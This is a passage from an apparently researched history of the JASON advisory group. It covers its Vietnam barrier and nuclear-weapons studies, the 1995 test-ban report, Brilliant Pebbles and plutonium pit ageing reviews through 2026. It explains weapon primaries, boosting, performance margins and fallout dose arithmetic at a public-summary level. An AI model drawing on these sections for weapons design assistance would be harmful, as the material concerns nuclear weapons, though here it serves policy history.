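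The physicist Freeman Dyson, a long-standing Jason, denied that the barrier was JASON's work. In a 1998 interview, published by Web of Stories as *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, he attributed it to a separate, higher-level group in Massachusetts that called itself JASON East and shared JASON's administration. But the report has "JASON Division" on its title page and lists the JASON founder Marvin Goldberger, JASON's chair Hal Lewis and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann among its contributors. Deitchman remembered sketching the scheme with five Jasons at a girls' school in Massachusetts and working it out over the summer in California.

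Dyson's memory has some basis. A group of scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had sent McNamara a barrier proposal in March 1966, and Deitchman and colleagues mention a parallel group that studied the border fence. But JASON produced the air-supported design.

### The case against nuclear weapons

Dyson's part in the war began with a remark at a cocktail party. He told the interviewer that he heard Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who advised Johnson, say it might be fun to drop a nuclear weapon once in a while to see what the other side would do. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* attributes a slightly different version to an unnamed Pentagon official. The physicist Steven Weinberg remembered only a rumour that somebody in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing the idea. Deitchman had often heard military planners say that "a few nukes" would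 close the mountain passes into Laos, and thought McNamara might have encouraged a study.

Whatever prompted the analysis, Dyson, Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright did it on their own initiative. Today, JASON members would first have to find an agency willing to request such a study.

Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, considered only strikes on military targets within the war zone, and excluded the destruction of North Vietnamese or Chinese cities. They spent three man-months on the work and called it "only a beginning". They argue first that targets were scarce. In war games by the Research Analysis Corporation, which worked for the Army, each nuclear strike caused about 100 casualties among troops fighting large conventional battles. The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, moved in small groups under forest cover,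 so they were hard to find, and a bigger bomb would not help with that. In one Army exercise, an observation plane flew eight sorties over infantry, artillery and tanks without spotting a single target.

Nuclear weapons were suited to some fixed targets. They could put North Vietnam's ten working airfields out of action and destroy bridges more reliably than ordinary bombs. A few hundred large ones could block the mountain trails by flattening the forest, but the authors guessed that 50,000 men could reopen many of the trails in a month or two. Further strikes would achieve much less, because "a tree can only be blown down once".

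They also worked out whether radioactive fallout could close a border. Suppose that bombs spread the fission products of *Y* megatons evenly along a front *L* miles long. A man who walks across two weeks later, at three miles an hour, receives a dose of about

800 × *Y* / *L* rem.

The depth of the contaminated belt does not change a soldier's dose, because the same fallout spread over a deeper belt is thinner but takes longer to cross. If soldiers could accept a dose of 40 rem, even a minimal barrier would need one megaton for every 20 miles, renewed every two weeks. A 100-mile front would need 130 megatons a year. The fallout would also drift. Civilians 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem in each fortnight when the wind blew towards them, and roughly 400 rem in a year, enough to threaten their lives.

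The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had run war games with much more encouraging results. In one, 34 nuclear weapons killed 33,000 invaders in 26 days, or about 970 per weapon. In another, 208 weapons killed 140,000, or about 670 per weapon. The Army games had produced about 100 casualties per strike. Dyson and colleagues thought the RAND figures were probably ten times too high, mainly because the RAND players had not let the enemy adapt. In one game, 310,000 men marched through mountain passes within a few days. Dyson and colleagues expected that any of the games would end in stalemate if played for years instead of weeks.

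Replacing the existing air campaign against supply lines with nuclear weapons would take about 3,000 of them a year. JASON reached this number by dividing a year's bombing sorties by 12, RAND's estimate of how many ordinary attacks one nuclear weapon was worth. Even then, porters and bicycles would get through.

American forces, by contrast, were excellent targets because they were concentrated at 14 bases, with about 70 target areas packed with men, stores or vehicles. A coordinated attack with about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons, each somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, could leave US fighting capability in Vietnam "essentially annihilated" if every weapon arrived. The study raised the number needed to 150 to allow for weapons that failed or fell into American hands. China could not supply that many, but the Soviet Union easily could. Sheltering men, aircraft and stores would cost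 roughly a tenth of what the United States had invested in its bases, and would warn the enemy that the United States expected a nuclear war.

This part of the argument depends on the Soviet Union being willing to supply the weapons. Dyson said in 1998 that the United States would have lost within a couple of weeks, but the report was more cautious, acknowledging that fear of a general war might deter Moscow and Beijing from responding at all. Even then, it predicted serious harm, because American use would weaken the worldwide taboo on nuclear weapons and encourage guerrillas elsewhere to acquire them. It called the political effects "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic.

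### The reasons left out

The authors wrote that they wanted to avoid "political and moral judgments", but their chapter on politics makes some political ones. Weinberg later explained in *What is JASON?* that they left out moral judgments because raising ethical issues would have cast doubt on the impartiality of the analysis, and because any reader would feel just as capable of making such judgments. But he admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and that he would not have helped to write the report if he had expected different ones.

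Weinberg insisted that the analysis was honest, and the report mostly supports him. The authors show their assumptions, flag their guesses and concede points to the other side. For instance, they had "no reason to doubt" that nuclear weapons could defeat a Chinese army that fought in large formations. They may have favoured their own conclusion in places. The sorties calculation gives 2,400 weapons a year, which they rounded up to 3,000, partly because the year had included a 37-day pause in the bombing. Correcting for the pause gives about 2,700. The difference does not affect the argument, and a sceptical general could have checked it.

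A general could not have known that these four men would probably not have written a report in favour of nuclear weapons. If scientists analyse only the questions whose answers they expect to like, every report can be accurate and the collection still misleading. A sponsor can guard against this by asking people with different views the same question.

Leaving out the ethics also made the report's case for restraint depend entirely on military facts. That case would have been weaker if China had invaded in massed columns, or if a new weapon had made small targets easier to find. Weinberg's objection to nuclear war presumably would not have changed. Still, he was probably right about his audience. McNamara did not need physicists to tell him that nuclear war was wrong, and officers who were considering it were more likely to listen to an argument about airfields and exposed bases.

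### Did the report change policy?

Deitchman thought the report had an effect. When he returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966, after the authors had briefed the rest of JASON on their results, he heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He inferred that McNamara had either stopped the discussion or refused to consider the idea. Gordon MacDonald, a Jason who was executive vice-president of the Institute for Defense Analyses at the time, made a much stronger claim in 1998. He said that the report's grim picture had a major effect on both Johnson and McNamara, and that it was central to the disagreements with the Joint Chiefs that led to McNamara's resignation.

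These recollections come from men with ties to JASON or its host, more than 30 years later, and no known document confirms them. Deitchman warned readers that his memory might be unreliable, and he could not recall anyone discussing the nuclear study at the meetings with McNaughton and McNamara. Lewis, JASON's chair in 1966, told the Nautilus Institute, a research group on nuclear policy, that the study had been no big deal. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's former research chief, did not recall any briefing on it, although Deitchman pointed out that Brown had probably left that post by then. Dyson did not know whether the report had any effect, and Weinberg never learned whether there had been a serious plan that the report could have stopped.

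Some talk of using nuclear weapons continued. On 1 February 1968, with Khe Sanh under siege, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked the commander in the Pacific to look at nuclear options for relieving the base. Deitchman agreed in the interview that he could speak only about what he had heard himself.

McNamara probably received the nuclear results, and they may well have hardened his opposition. MacDonald's larger claim needs better evidence, especially as McNamara was also at odds with the Joint Chiefs over conventional bombing. The barrier study left evidence of its influence in orders, budgets and bulldozed land, but advice against doing something rarely leaves such evidence. The missing documents therefore do not prove that the nuclear report was useless, though without them nobody can credit it with preventing a nuclear attack.

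### Secrecy, protest and resignations

The report's title became public long before its contents. JASON's lists of titles were not secret, so physicists in France and Italy could see that Dyson had written about nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, and some assumed that the report recommended using them. The authors had opposed their use, but Weinberg could not tell the physicists what the report said while the Pentagon, which owned it, kept it classified.

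Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute found the report's title in a government database in 1984 and requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* recounts what followed. The Pentagon sent a pro forma reply and then nothing for years. Nautilus filed again in 1988 and revived the request in 1999. The report then went to the Department of Energy for review, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 officials required another check. Dyson supplied a statement that nothing in the report justified withholding it. A redacted copy arrived on 4 December 2002, 18 years after the first request, and became public the following March, as Kucia reported in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*.

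By then the protests were long over. In 1972 young physicists stopped Gell-Mann from speaking at the Collège de France in Paris and later at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, according to *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in Post-War Italy's Cultural Context* (2020). When protesters confronted Eugene Wigner, one of the founders of Project 137, in Trieste that year, he held up his own banner saying their accusations flattered him. Dyson recalled physical harassment of Gell-Mann, Sidney Drell and others in the United States, especially at Columbia University. Somebody burned down MacDonald's garage, and Richard Garwin was called a "baby killer".

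The protesters' serious charge was that scientists who advise a government from inside help it fight its war, whatever they privately think of it. The barrier is good evidence for this. Some of its designers thought the bombing was failing, and they spent their summer on mines and cluster bombs. Secrecy made matters worse. JASON told McNamara in 1966 that the bombing was not working, but the public learned of this finding only from a leak five years later. If several eminent physicists had said so publicly in 1966, they might have lost their access, but voters and Congress would have had the information during the bombing.

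Dyson drew the opposite lesson from his work for the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in the Second World War. The worse the government behaved, he felt, "the more I needed to talk to them". He also saw no reason to resign over something he had not done, since leaving would only have strengthened the critics' case. The nuclear study partly supports him. An outsider could have condemned nuclear weapons in 1966, but only someone with clearance could have read the classified war games and shown where they went wrong.

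JASON's members were divided over the war. Weinberg remembered that some saw it as a military problem they could help with, some thought it a nasty business best ended by winning, and others, including himself, wanted nothing to do with it. The astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter resigned because he wanted no association with the government while it was fighting the war. Dyson, who respected that decision, agreed with his interviewer that Weinberg and Francis Low had also left. Keith Brueckner, a founder, had stepped away in 1963, before the controversy. *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023) reports that he and his wife later hosted an anti-war fundraising event with Jane Fonda and Donald Sutherland.

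JASON survived the resignations, and some of those who stayed moved towards unclassified work on energy and the environment, including acid rain and global warming. JASON also continued its military work for the same Pentagon agency.

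## Nuclear tests and the test ban, 1995

In the summer of 1995 the US government had to decide how large an explosion, if any, a treaty banning nuclear tests should allow. JASON reported in early August that small tests would reveal little about the country's ageing weapons. A week later President Bill Clinton proposed a ban with no exceptions. Finkbeiner treats JASON's work on test bans as the one area where outsiders can see its influence, but in their statements that month, officials mostly gave other reasons for Clinton's choice.

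### Four pounds, ten tons or 500 tons

Congress suspended US nuclear testing in 1992. The law allowed up to 15 more tests, to fix specific safety or reliability problems, and required testing to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2019) recalls a meeting in spring 1993 at which the weapons laboratories asked for all 15. Livermore and Los Alamos wanted six each, and the other three were for Britain. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, doubted the technical case. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and JASON member, favoured the tests on political grounds, because he thought the Senate would never approve a treaty that the laboratory directors opposed.

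Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, was not persuaded. As von Hippel remembers it, the head of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, then offered in effect to accept a halt to testing if the laboratories kept getting as much money as they had for testing. This was the origin of the stockpile stewardship programme, which uses computer simulations, lasers and experiments without a nuclear explosion to check that old weapons still work. A White House official kept the Energy Department's weapons budget at or above $3.6 billion a year.

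By 1995 negotiators in Geneva could not agree on which tests the treaty should exempt. The United States wanted to allow hydronuclear tests, which release less nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT. Russia wanted to allow tests of up to ten tons. According to The Independent, a British newspaper, US defence secretary William Perry told reporters that the Pentagon was considering no tests, tests of a few pounds, or tests of several hundred tons.

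The Pentagon chose 500 tons. Robert Bell, a National Security Council official, explained its thinking in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that nobody would need tests once the stewardship programme was complete, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried that before then an indispensable weapon might develop a fault so basic that engineers had to rebuild the whole design, and it wanted the right to test the rebuilt version.

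### What each size of test could show

The first stage of a US warhead, the primary, contains a hollow plutonium core called a pit, surrounded by chemical explosive. The explosive crushes the pit until a chain reaction starts. In a step called boosting, the heat then ignites a small amount of hydrogen gas inside the pit, and the fusing gas releases neutrons that greatly speed up the reaction. A primary that boosts properly sets off the second stage, which normally supplies most of the energy. Each weapon has a performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield its primary is expected to produce and the lowest yield that will set off the second stage, and ageing matters if it uses up that margin.

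The Energy Department asked JASON how much further tests would add to confidence in these weapons. JASON's answer appears in *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), a short public summary of a classified report. Drell chaired the group of 14, which included Freeman Dyson and Richard Garwin. Four other members came from the weapons laboratories: John Kammerdiener and John Richter of Los Alamos, Seymour Sack of Livermore and Robert Peurifoy of Sandia. Their presence made it hard for the laboratories to dismiss the report as the work of professors who had never built a bomb. But they were also, to some extent, judging weapons that they or their colleagues had designed.

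The group started from more than 1,000 past US tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. It found every weapon's margin adequate. It attributed past faults that had needed nuclear tests to resolve mainly to incomplete or inadequate design work, which had since been corrected. The figures for each weapon are in the classified text, so outsiders have to take these findings on trust, though they can follow the argument about test sizes much more easily.

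Keeping the yield of a hydronuclear test within its limit of four pounds of TNT requires drastic changes to the primary, so the test can't reveal a small loss of margin in the unaltered weapon. At best it can confirm that a weapon will not produce a nuclear yield if its explosive is accidentally set off at a single point, and the group saw no need to confirm that again. Tests of up to 100 tons would show only part of the fission process before boosting, and the results would be "possibly misleading".

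At a yield of about 500 tons, the boost gas ignites and begins to burn. From such a test, designers can estimate with some confidence how an identical primary would perform with full boosting. This was the strongest argument for small tests, and Drell and colleagues accepted the physics. But the concern is about weapons that a factory rebuilds decades later, perhaps with different processes, and only tests of the rebuilt weapons would show whether they still boost. A few years of testing would improve the theory and the computer codes but would not answer that question. The tests would have to continue indefinitely, so the treaty would limit the size of tests instead of banning them.

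Repairing a very serious fault would probably require a much larger test. To certify the repair, engineers might have to fire the primary at full yield and ignite the second stage, an explosion of more than about 10 kilotons. No test ban could allow that, so the panel relied on the clause, standard in US treaties, that lets a country withdraw when its "supreme national interest" requires it.

The panel wanted to continue experiments in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It found the experiments useful and thought the treaty should permit them.

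The study supported a permanent ban on certain conditions. The government would have to pay for stewardship steadily over decades, keep factories able to replace ageing parts, and retain scientists in a field that had lost "some of its glamor and excitement". It should raise the margins, for example by adjusting the boost gas or replacing it more often, and avoid well-meant improvements that could make a weapon less reliable. It would also have to be ready to use the withdrawal clause. The study assumed that the United States would continue its practice of not designing new nuclear weapons, so its conclusions don't apply if the government wants new ones.

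### How much the report influenced Clinton

The summary came early enough that it could have influenced Clinton's decision. It is dated 3 August, and officials cleared it for release the next day. Clinton decided on the evening of 10 August and announced his decision on the 11th.

Clinton gave diplomatic reasons in a letter that day to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. The Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has released the letter in a folder of National Security Council cables. Clinton argued that countries without nuclear weapons would refuse a treaty that let only the five recognised nuclear powers keep testing, and that if every country had the same right, those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use small tests to improve their weapons. He added that several governments thought the four-pound limit favoured the United States.

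Clinton's written statement, which Bell read out, relied on O'Leary and the laboratory directors for technical assurances. Bell said that the prospects of negotiating a 500-ton limit were "very remote", and that the withdrawal clause would deal with the Pentagon's worry with less diplomatic harm. In his shorter spoken announcement, the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), Clinton thanked the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, among others. None of these documents mentions JASON.

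One small piece of evidence from the time suggests the opposite. O'Leary (1995), in *Statement from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement*, promised that stewardship would "sustain a strong scientific and technical base", a phrase that also appears in JASON's summary. Her staff may have had the summary in front of them, although JASON could equally have taken the phrase from the department.

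Perry's role is less clear. His department asked for 500 tons and then accepted zero. The Independent wrote that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers, but Bell said the recommendation was unanimous and nobody had been overruled. Neither account shows whether Perry read JASON's report or why the department changed its position.

Finkbeiner made the strongest claim for the study's influence in 2011, writing that it allowed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty. Von Hippel, who had campaigned against testing, puts the turning point in 1993, when O'Leary turned down the 15 tests and the laboratories accepted stewardship money instead. Most likely, Clinton already had diplomatic reasons to want a zero-yield treaty, and JASON made it much easier to defend. Its panel, which included four weapons experts, had found that the exemptions he was giving up were worth little.

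In the Senate, both sides claimed that the report supported them. On 4 August, the day of its release, senators voted to keep money for hydronuclear experiments, defeating an amendment by James Exon of Nebraska that would have removed it. The Congressional Record (1995) shows that they were still arguing a month later over whether the JASON team had supported the experiments. The summary is fairly clear that it had not, but the team did endorse experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

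### Would confidence last without tests?

Spring (1995) made the critics' case in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He argued that the United States could not keep its weapons reliable without testing them, and that it would need new designs in any case. He noted that JASON had conceded that tests below a kiloton could add to long-term confidence, and that a panel chaired by Drell in 1990 had found tests necessary. He could not explain the change. Part of the explanation may be that the 1990 panel dealt with warhead safety. By 1993 the only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine warheads, and the Navy had refused it, according to von Hippel.

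The laboratories had refined US warheads to get the most yield from the least weight, which left little room for error. They argued that heavier Russian designs would survive a test ban better. JASON acknowledged the more general concern that small changes in replaced parts could add up over the years and reduce confidence in the warheads.

Critics of nuclear weapons distrusted JASON too. The Los Alamos Study Group wanted careful scrutiny of an earlier JASON study of stewardship, because it expected the study to influence the policy debates of 1995. The Energy Department already liked the draft, and in October 1994 it was looking forward to reprinting the study for wide distribution. In its 1995 report, JASON told its sponsor that the tests had little value but that the sponsor's expensive new stewardship programme was essential.

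JASON's advice has mostly proved sound so far. Von Hippel reports that the laboratories increased the margins by adding boost gas, much as the panel had suggested, and that by 2008 most of the US weapons establishment believed it could maintain the existing designs indefinitely without tests. In 2006 JASON took up the separate question of whether the plutonium would last. The stewardship programme has been expensive. By 2019 the Energy Department's inflation-adjusted spending on weapons was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80% since the Cold War. Stewardship accounts for only part of the increase.

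None of this proves that the weapons would work. The laboratories certify them using simulations, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A sceptic can always reply that the only conclusive experiment, a full nuclear test, is forbidden.

Another objection is that countries could cheat. Clinton admitted that existing monitoring could not reliably detect very small tests, and JASON had not studied the problem in detail. JASON's finding that such tests have limited value applies to the United States, which had already set off a thousand nuclear explosions. A less experienced country might learn more from them. The National Academy of Sciences later concluded that the treaty's benefits far outweighed anything a country could gain by cheating with very small tests.

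### The treaty after 1996

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, when it failed to win even a simple majority. One reason was doubt about whether US nuclear weapons would stay reliable without testing. Many Republicans also thought other countries would cheat, and their leaders kept the debate too short for supporters to rally public opinion.

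The treaty is not in force in 2026. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and in 2019 von Hippel counted 36 that had ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The US moratorium outlasted the Senate vote, but it rests on policy, so a president can reverse it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* notes that the State Department has reported since 2019 that Russia carried out weapons experiments with some nuclear yield. In late 2025 President Trump cited secret Russian and Chinese testing and called for the United States to test too. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

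### Brilliant Pebbles, 1989

John Cornwall, a physicist on the 1995 panel, had earlier led JASON's review of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put large numbers of small interceptors into orbit, each able to find and hit a Soviet missile without central control. The plan was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme known as "Star Wars". According to Donald Baucom's 2004 history of the project, the programme's chief scientist, O'Dean Judd, had already decided that the concept was sound and wanted a prestigious group to confirm it, while others feared that JASON would be biased against it.

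JASON found no "obvious technological show-stopper" in the system and supported further research, but it warned that readily available components might not perform well enough, that commercial electronics were not hardened against nuclear explosions, and that enemy countermeasures were a serious threat. It listed six kinds of countermeasure for further study. Judd later described the "show-stopper" phrase as a categorical endorsement. That reading is generous, because the same sentence goes on to name three problems.

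Despite the favourable review, Senate Democrats led by Sam Nunn cut the project's funding because they prioritised a ground-based system that complied with the treaty limiting missile defences. The Clinton administration cut it further. The order to stop work, issued on 1 December 1993, cited the budget.

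## Plutonium in ageing warheads, 2006 to 2026

The test-ban panel of 1995 expected the United States to keep its old warheads working by replacing parts as they aged, but the country had no ready supply of new pits. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made them in bulk during the Cold War, had closed in 1989. The next production run that *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) describes took place at Los Alamos, which made 31 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011.

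The country needs new factories quickly if its old plutonium pits are about to fail, but has time to find out more first if they will last a century. Critics expect the factory planned for South Carolina to cost more than $30 billion. JASON examined how long pits last at length in 2006, briefly in 2019, and again in a study dated March 2026. It had already worked on ageing warheads in *Signatures of Aging* (Drell, Jeanloz and colleagues, 1998) and *Remanufacture* (Drell, Jeanloz and colleagues, 1999), and in 2009 it studied how to extend the lives of whole warheads.

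### How a pit ages

The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that a weapon's second stage fails completely if the primary, which contains the plutonium pit, releases too little energy. A small loss of performance in the pit can therefore eliminate most of the weapon's yield.

Most of the plutonium is plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,100 years. The share of atoms that have decayed after *t* years is

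1 − 2^(−*t* / 24,100).

About 0.14% of the plutonium-239 in a pit decays in 50 years, and 0.29% in a century. Losing so little fuel hardly matters, but each decay also damages the metal around it. The plutonium nucleus emits an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and becomes a uranium nucleus that recoils the other way. Together they knock more than a thousand nearby atoms out of position, so over 50 years the average atom in a pit moves at least once.

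The helium stays in the metal and can collect in tiny bubbles. After 50 years, a kilogram of plutonium contains enough helium to fill about 0.14 litres at room temperature and ordinary pressure, roughly twice the volume of the metal.

Plutonium-241 changes the pit's composition faster than the more common plutonium-239. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's 2006 study, puts it at about 0.5% of the alloy. It has a half-life of 14.4 years and decays into americium, which undergoes fission less readily. About nine-tenths of it decays in 50 years, so it accounts for about three times as many decayed atoms as plutonium-239. Even so, if these changes in composition were the only effect of ageing, pits could last from several hundred to more than a thousand years.

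Physicists worried more about the crystal structure. Most pits use a form of plutonium called the delta phase, which a little gallium keeps stable. Another form, the alpha phase, is denser, and the two differ in volume by nearly 20%. If radiation damage changed the metal from delta to alpha, the pit could crack or change shape.

Annealing repairs part of the damage, as many displaced atoms move through the solid metal and settle back into gaps in the crystal. Hemley and colleagues found that annealing was substantial and that the alloys kept their integrity.

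They also saw no sign of void swelling, which affects metals in nuclear reactors. Radiation leaves empty sites in the metal that gather into holes, and the metal expands. In metals that swell this way, an extra atom squeezed into the crystal expands it by more than an empty site shrinks it, and the strain builds up until voids form. Calculations for delta-phase plutonium gave the opposite result, which also suggested that voids would not form.

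Nobody has a century-old pit to examine, so the laboratories make artificially old plutonium by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239. Los Alamos National Laboratory estimates that four years of this treatment equals about 60 years of natural ageing. But annealing, which repairs damage from the decay, does not speed up with it. Researchers therefore keep samples at different temperatures to try to restore the balance between damage and repair, and they compare the results with naturally aged metal.

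### When a pit counts as too old

A pit's lifetime in JASON's sense depends on the weapon around it. Scientists compare the primary's performance margin, *M*, with the uncertainty, *U*, which is the possible error in their estimates. The laboratories must certify the weapons every year, which requires *M* to be larger than *U*. As plutonium ages, the margin may shrink and the uncertainty may grow, and the pit reaches the end of its life at the age *T* when

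*M*(*T*) = *U*(*T*).

In the simplest case, scientists know exactly how fast ageing reduces the margin. If the margin starts at *M*₀ and falls by *S* each year while the uncertainty stays at *U*₀, then

*T* = (*M*₀ − *U*₀) / *S*.

In practice *S* has its own error, and Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with thin margins the answer depends heavily on how one handles that error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *U*₀ is 5 units, the margin falls by 0.02 a year, and the error on that rate is 0.03 a year. A weapon with a starting margin of 20 lasts 300 years if one adds the errors, or about 380 if one treats them as independent and combines their squares. A weapon with a starting margin of 5.5 lasts 10 years by the first method or about 23 by the second. The plutonium is the same in both weapons. More research on it would help, but adding margin to the second weapon would help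 more. For this reason JASON called ageing secondary to the management of margins.

### The century finding, 2006

According to Arms Control Today, warheads seldom stayed in the arsenal for more than about 25 years during the Cold War because new designs replaced them. The laboratories had estimated that plutonium pits would last 45 to 60 years. Congress ordered a JASON review in the defence bill for fiscal 2005, while Los Alamos and Livermore were preparing new estimates for the NNSA.

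A 13-member JASON team, which included Drell, Freeman Dyson and John Cornwall, took briefings from the laboratories between July 2004 and June 2006 and checked their methods, but did not measure any plutonium itself. The evidence came from past underground tests of pits of various ages, experiments on natural and artificially aged plutonium, and computer simulations of ageing primaries. Some measurements from the underground tests were accurate to 1–3%.

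The panel found no degradation of near-term concern. Most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" as far as plutonium was concerned, and for the others the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already applying them. These lifetimes were lower bounds, so the finding did not mean that pits would fail soon after 100 years.

The laboratories were slightly more cautious. Their minimum was 85 years for the majority of pits in most weapons, according to the NNSA announcement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy. JASON's figure of 100 years is compatible with that minimum, but it is surprising that a panel known for rejecting bad ideas was more confident than the laboratories whose work it was reviewing.

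JASON pointed out that nobody knew how strong old plutonium would be when an explosion crushed a pit. Plutonium becomes stronger with age when researchers stretch it slowly, but an explosion crushes it extremely fast. The laboratories had tried to estimate the effect conservatively, but they had not yet allowed for other effects that might be larger and in the opposite direction. The panel asked for experiments under more realistic conditions and for samples with the equivalent of several centuries of ageing. By 2012, Livermore had samples equivalent to 150 years and reported no unexpected problems.

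FAS thought plans for replacing warheads ought to change completely after the finding that the plutonium would last a century, but that they probably would not. It argued that the replacement programme at the time existed mainly to maintain an industry that could make nuclear weapons, and that worries about old warheads were a weak excuse for it, an argument that came up again 20 years later.

### Extending the life of whole warheads, 2009

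In 2009 the NNSA asked JASON to compare three ways of keeping warheads in service. Refurbishment replaces old parts with nearly identical ones. Reuse takes surplus pits or second-stage parts from other types of warhead. Replacement uses modern designs, which can have larger margins and be easier to manufacture.

JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) found no evidence that accumulated changes had made it riskier to certify the deployed warheads. It concluded that methods similar to those already in use could extend the warheads' lives for decades with no expected loss of confidence. The government had changed the military requirements for some warheads to keep certifying them. JASON attributed this to a better understanding of how the weapons had originally performed, not to ageing.

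JASON's findings also gave some support to new designs, because putting more safety and security features inside the nuclear package of missile warheads would require reuse or replacement, at least with the technologies then available. JASON also warned that the programme for inspecting stored weapons was becoming inadequate, and that unstable funding and a sense that the work no longer mattered were driving away expertise. Arms Control Wonk's *JASON LEP Study* (2009) opened by declaring that warhead replacement was dead, or should be.

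In letters that Representative Michael Turner released in March 2010, the heads of the weapons laboratories disagreed with parts of the summary, according to Arms Control Today's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*. Sandia, which is responsible for the warheads' non-nuclear parts, objected that the finding about accumulated changes did not apply to those parts or to the warhead as a whole. The objection was reasonable, because JASON had defined "warhead" to include the associated non-nuclear components but its published findings contain little about how they age.

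### Three pages written in a hurry, 2019

By 2018 the NNSA had a plan to make at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A Senate spending committee asked for a new JASON review of plutonium ageing. NNSA (2020) told the Senate by letter that the request had been too broad for JASON to finish in the summer of 2019, so the agency, JASON and the committee's staff agreed on a short update first and a full study later if necessary. The update, dated 23 November 2019, was a three-page letter with a classified appendix.

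JASON saw no impending problem in the stockpile. But it noted that experiments since 2006 had found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium, and that the computer codes that predict a weapon's performance might be unreliable for very old pits. It said the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority over the previous decade. It also listed ways to gain margin without new pits, such as adjusting the boost gas or, with care, the explosive.

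In the letter, JASON nevertheless urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", alongside the research, because of the time needed to build factories and train people. Even in the best case, it expected the stockpile to include some 80-year-old pits before new ones could replace them. A pit made in 1985 turns 80 in 2065. If factories made 80 pits a year from 2030, they would have made 2,800 by then, for an arsenal of several thousand warheads.

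This precaution is sensible, but it rests on lead times, and JASON supported it without a new estimate of when any pit would fail. In the same letter, the panel called for focused research to establish how long ageing would take to cause unacceptable harm.

The NNSA had an interest in the answer because it wanted to build the factories. It had also rescued JASON a few months earlier, after the Pentagon ended the panel's contract. No evidence shows that either fact affected the advice. JASON's three-page letter also criticised the NNSA's research, and the panel's chair in 2019, Russell Hemley, had led the 2006 study that found that pits could last a century. But the recommendation was useful to the NNSA. Liang notes that the government used the letter to help justify its production plans, although it had adopted the main plan the year before.

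JASON's criticism of the research was also useful. In 2021 the NNSA began a ten-year programme on plutonium ageing. *Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the programme's cost at about $1 billion. GAO notes that independent evaluations before 2021 had found that this work was given too little priority, as JASON had written in 2019.

### The 2026 study

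Congress ordered a full JASON study in its energy and water spending act for fiscal 2024. The unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging*, has two pages of text and is dated 25 March 2026. JASON found that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the degradation seen so far does not call present performance into question.

The summary is also more specific than the 2019 letter about what has changed. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile showed no degradation relevant to weapons. After 2010, scientists began to see some ageing effects in naturally and artificially aged samples. The research programme has since compared old and new plutonium directly and improved the simulations. JASON expected it to deliver updated margins and uncertainties for each type of weapon by fiscal 2030.

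The biggest gap is in experiments on whole pits. The NNSA is building equipment in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The equipment includes a linear accelerator called Scorpius, which will take X-ray images of the metal as it implodes. Construction is behind schedule. JASON wanted the experiments done before fiscal 2030 if possible and by fiscal 2035 at the latest.

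JASON also warned that some statistical analyses rely on historical data that nobody collected to detect ageing, and called these analyses "multivariate, difficult, and risky". It wanted thorough documentation and outside peer review before anyone used the results for major decisions. The summary does not identify the analyses, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone had already used one to argue that pits were failing or that they were fine.

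JASON's main recommendation on production is that the NNSA "must prioritize" the subcritical experiments, "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with any future ageing problems. The words "as expeditiously as possible" do not appear, and JASON gives no production rate or deadline for the factories. It neither repeats nor withdraws the 100-year figure from 2006.

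### Blacked out in July, readable in August

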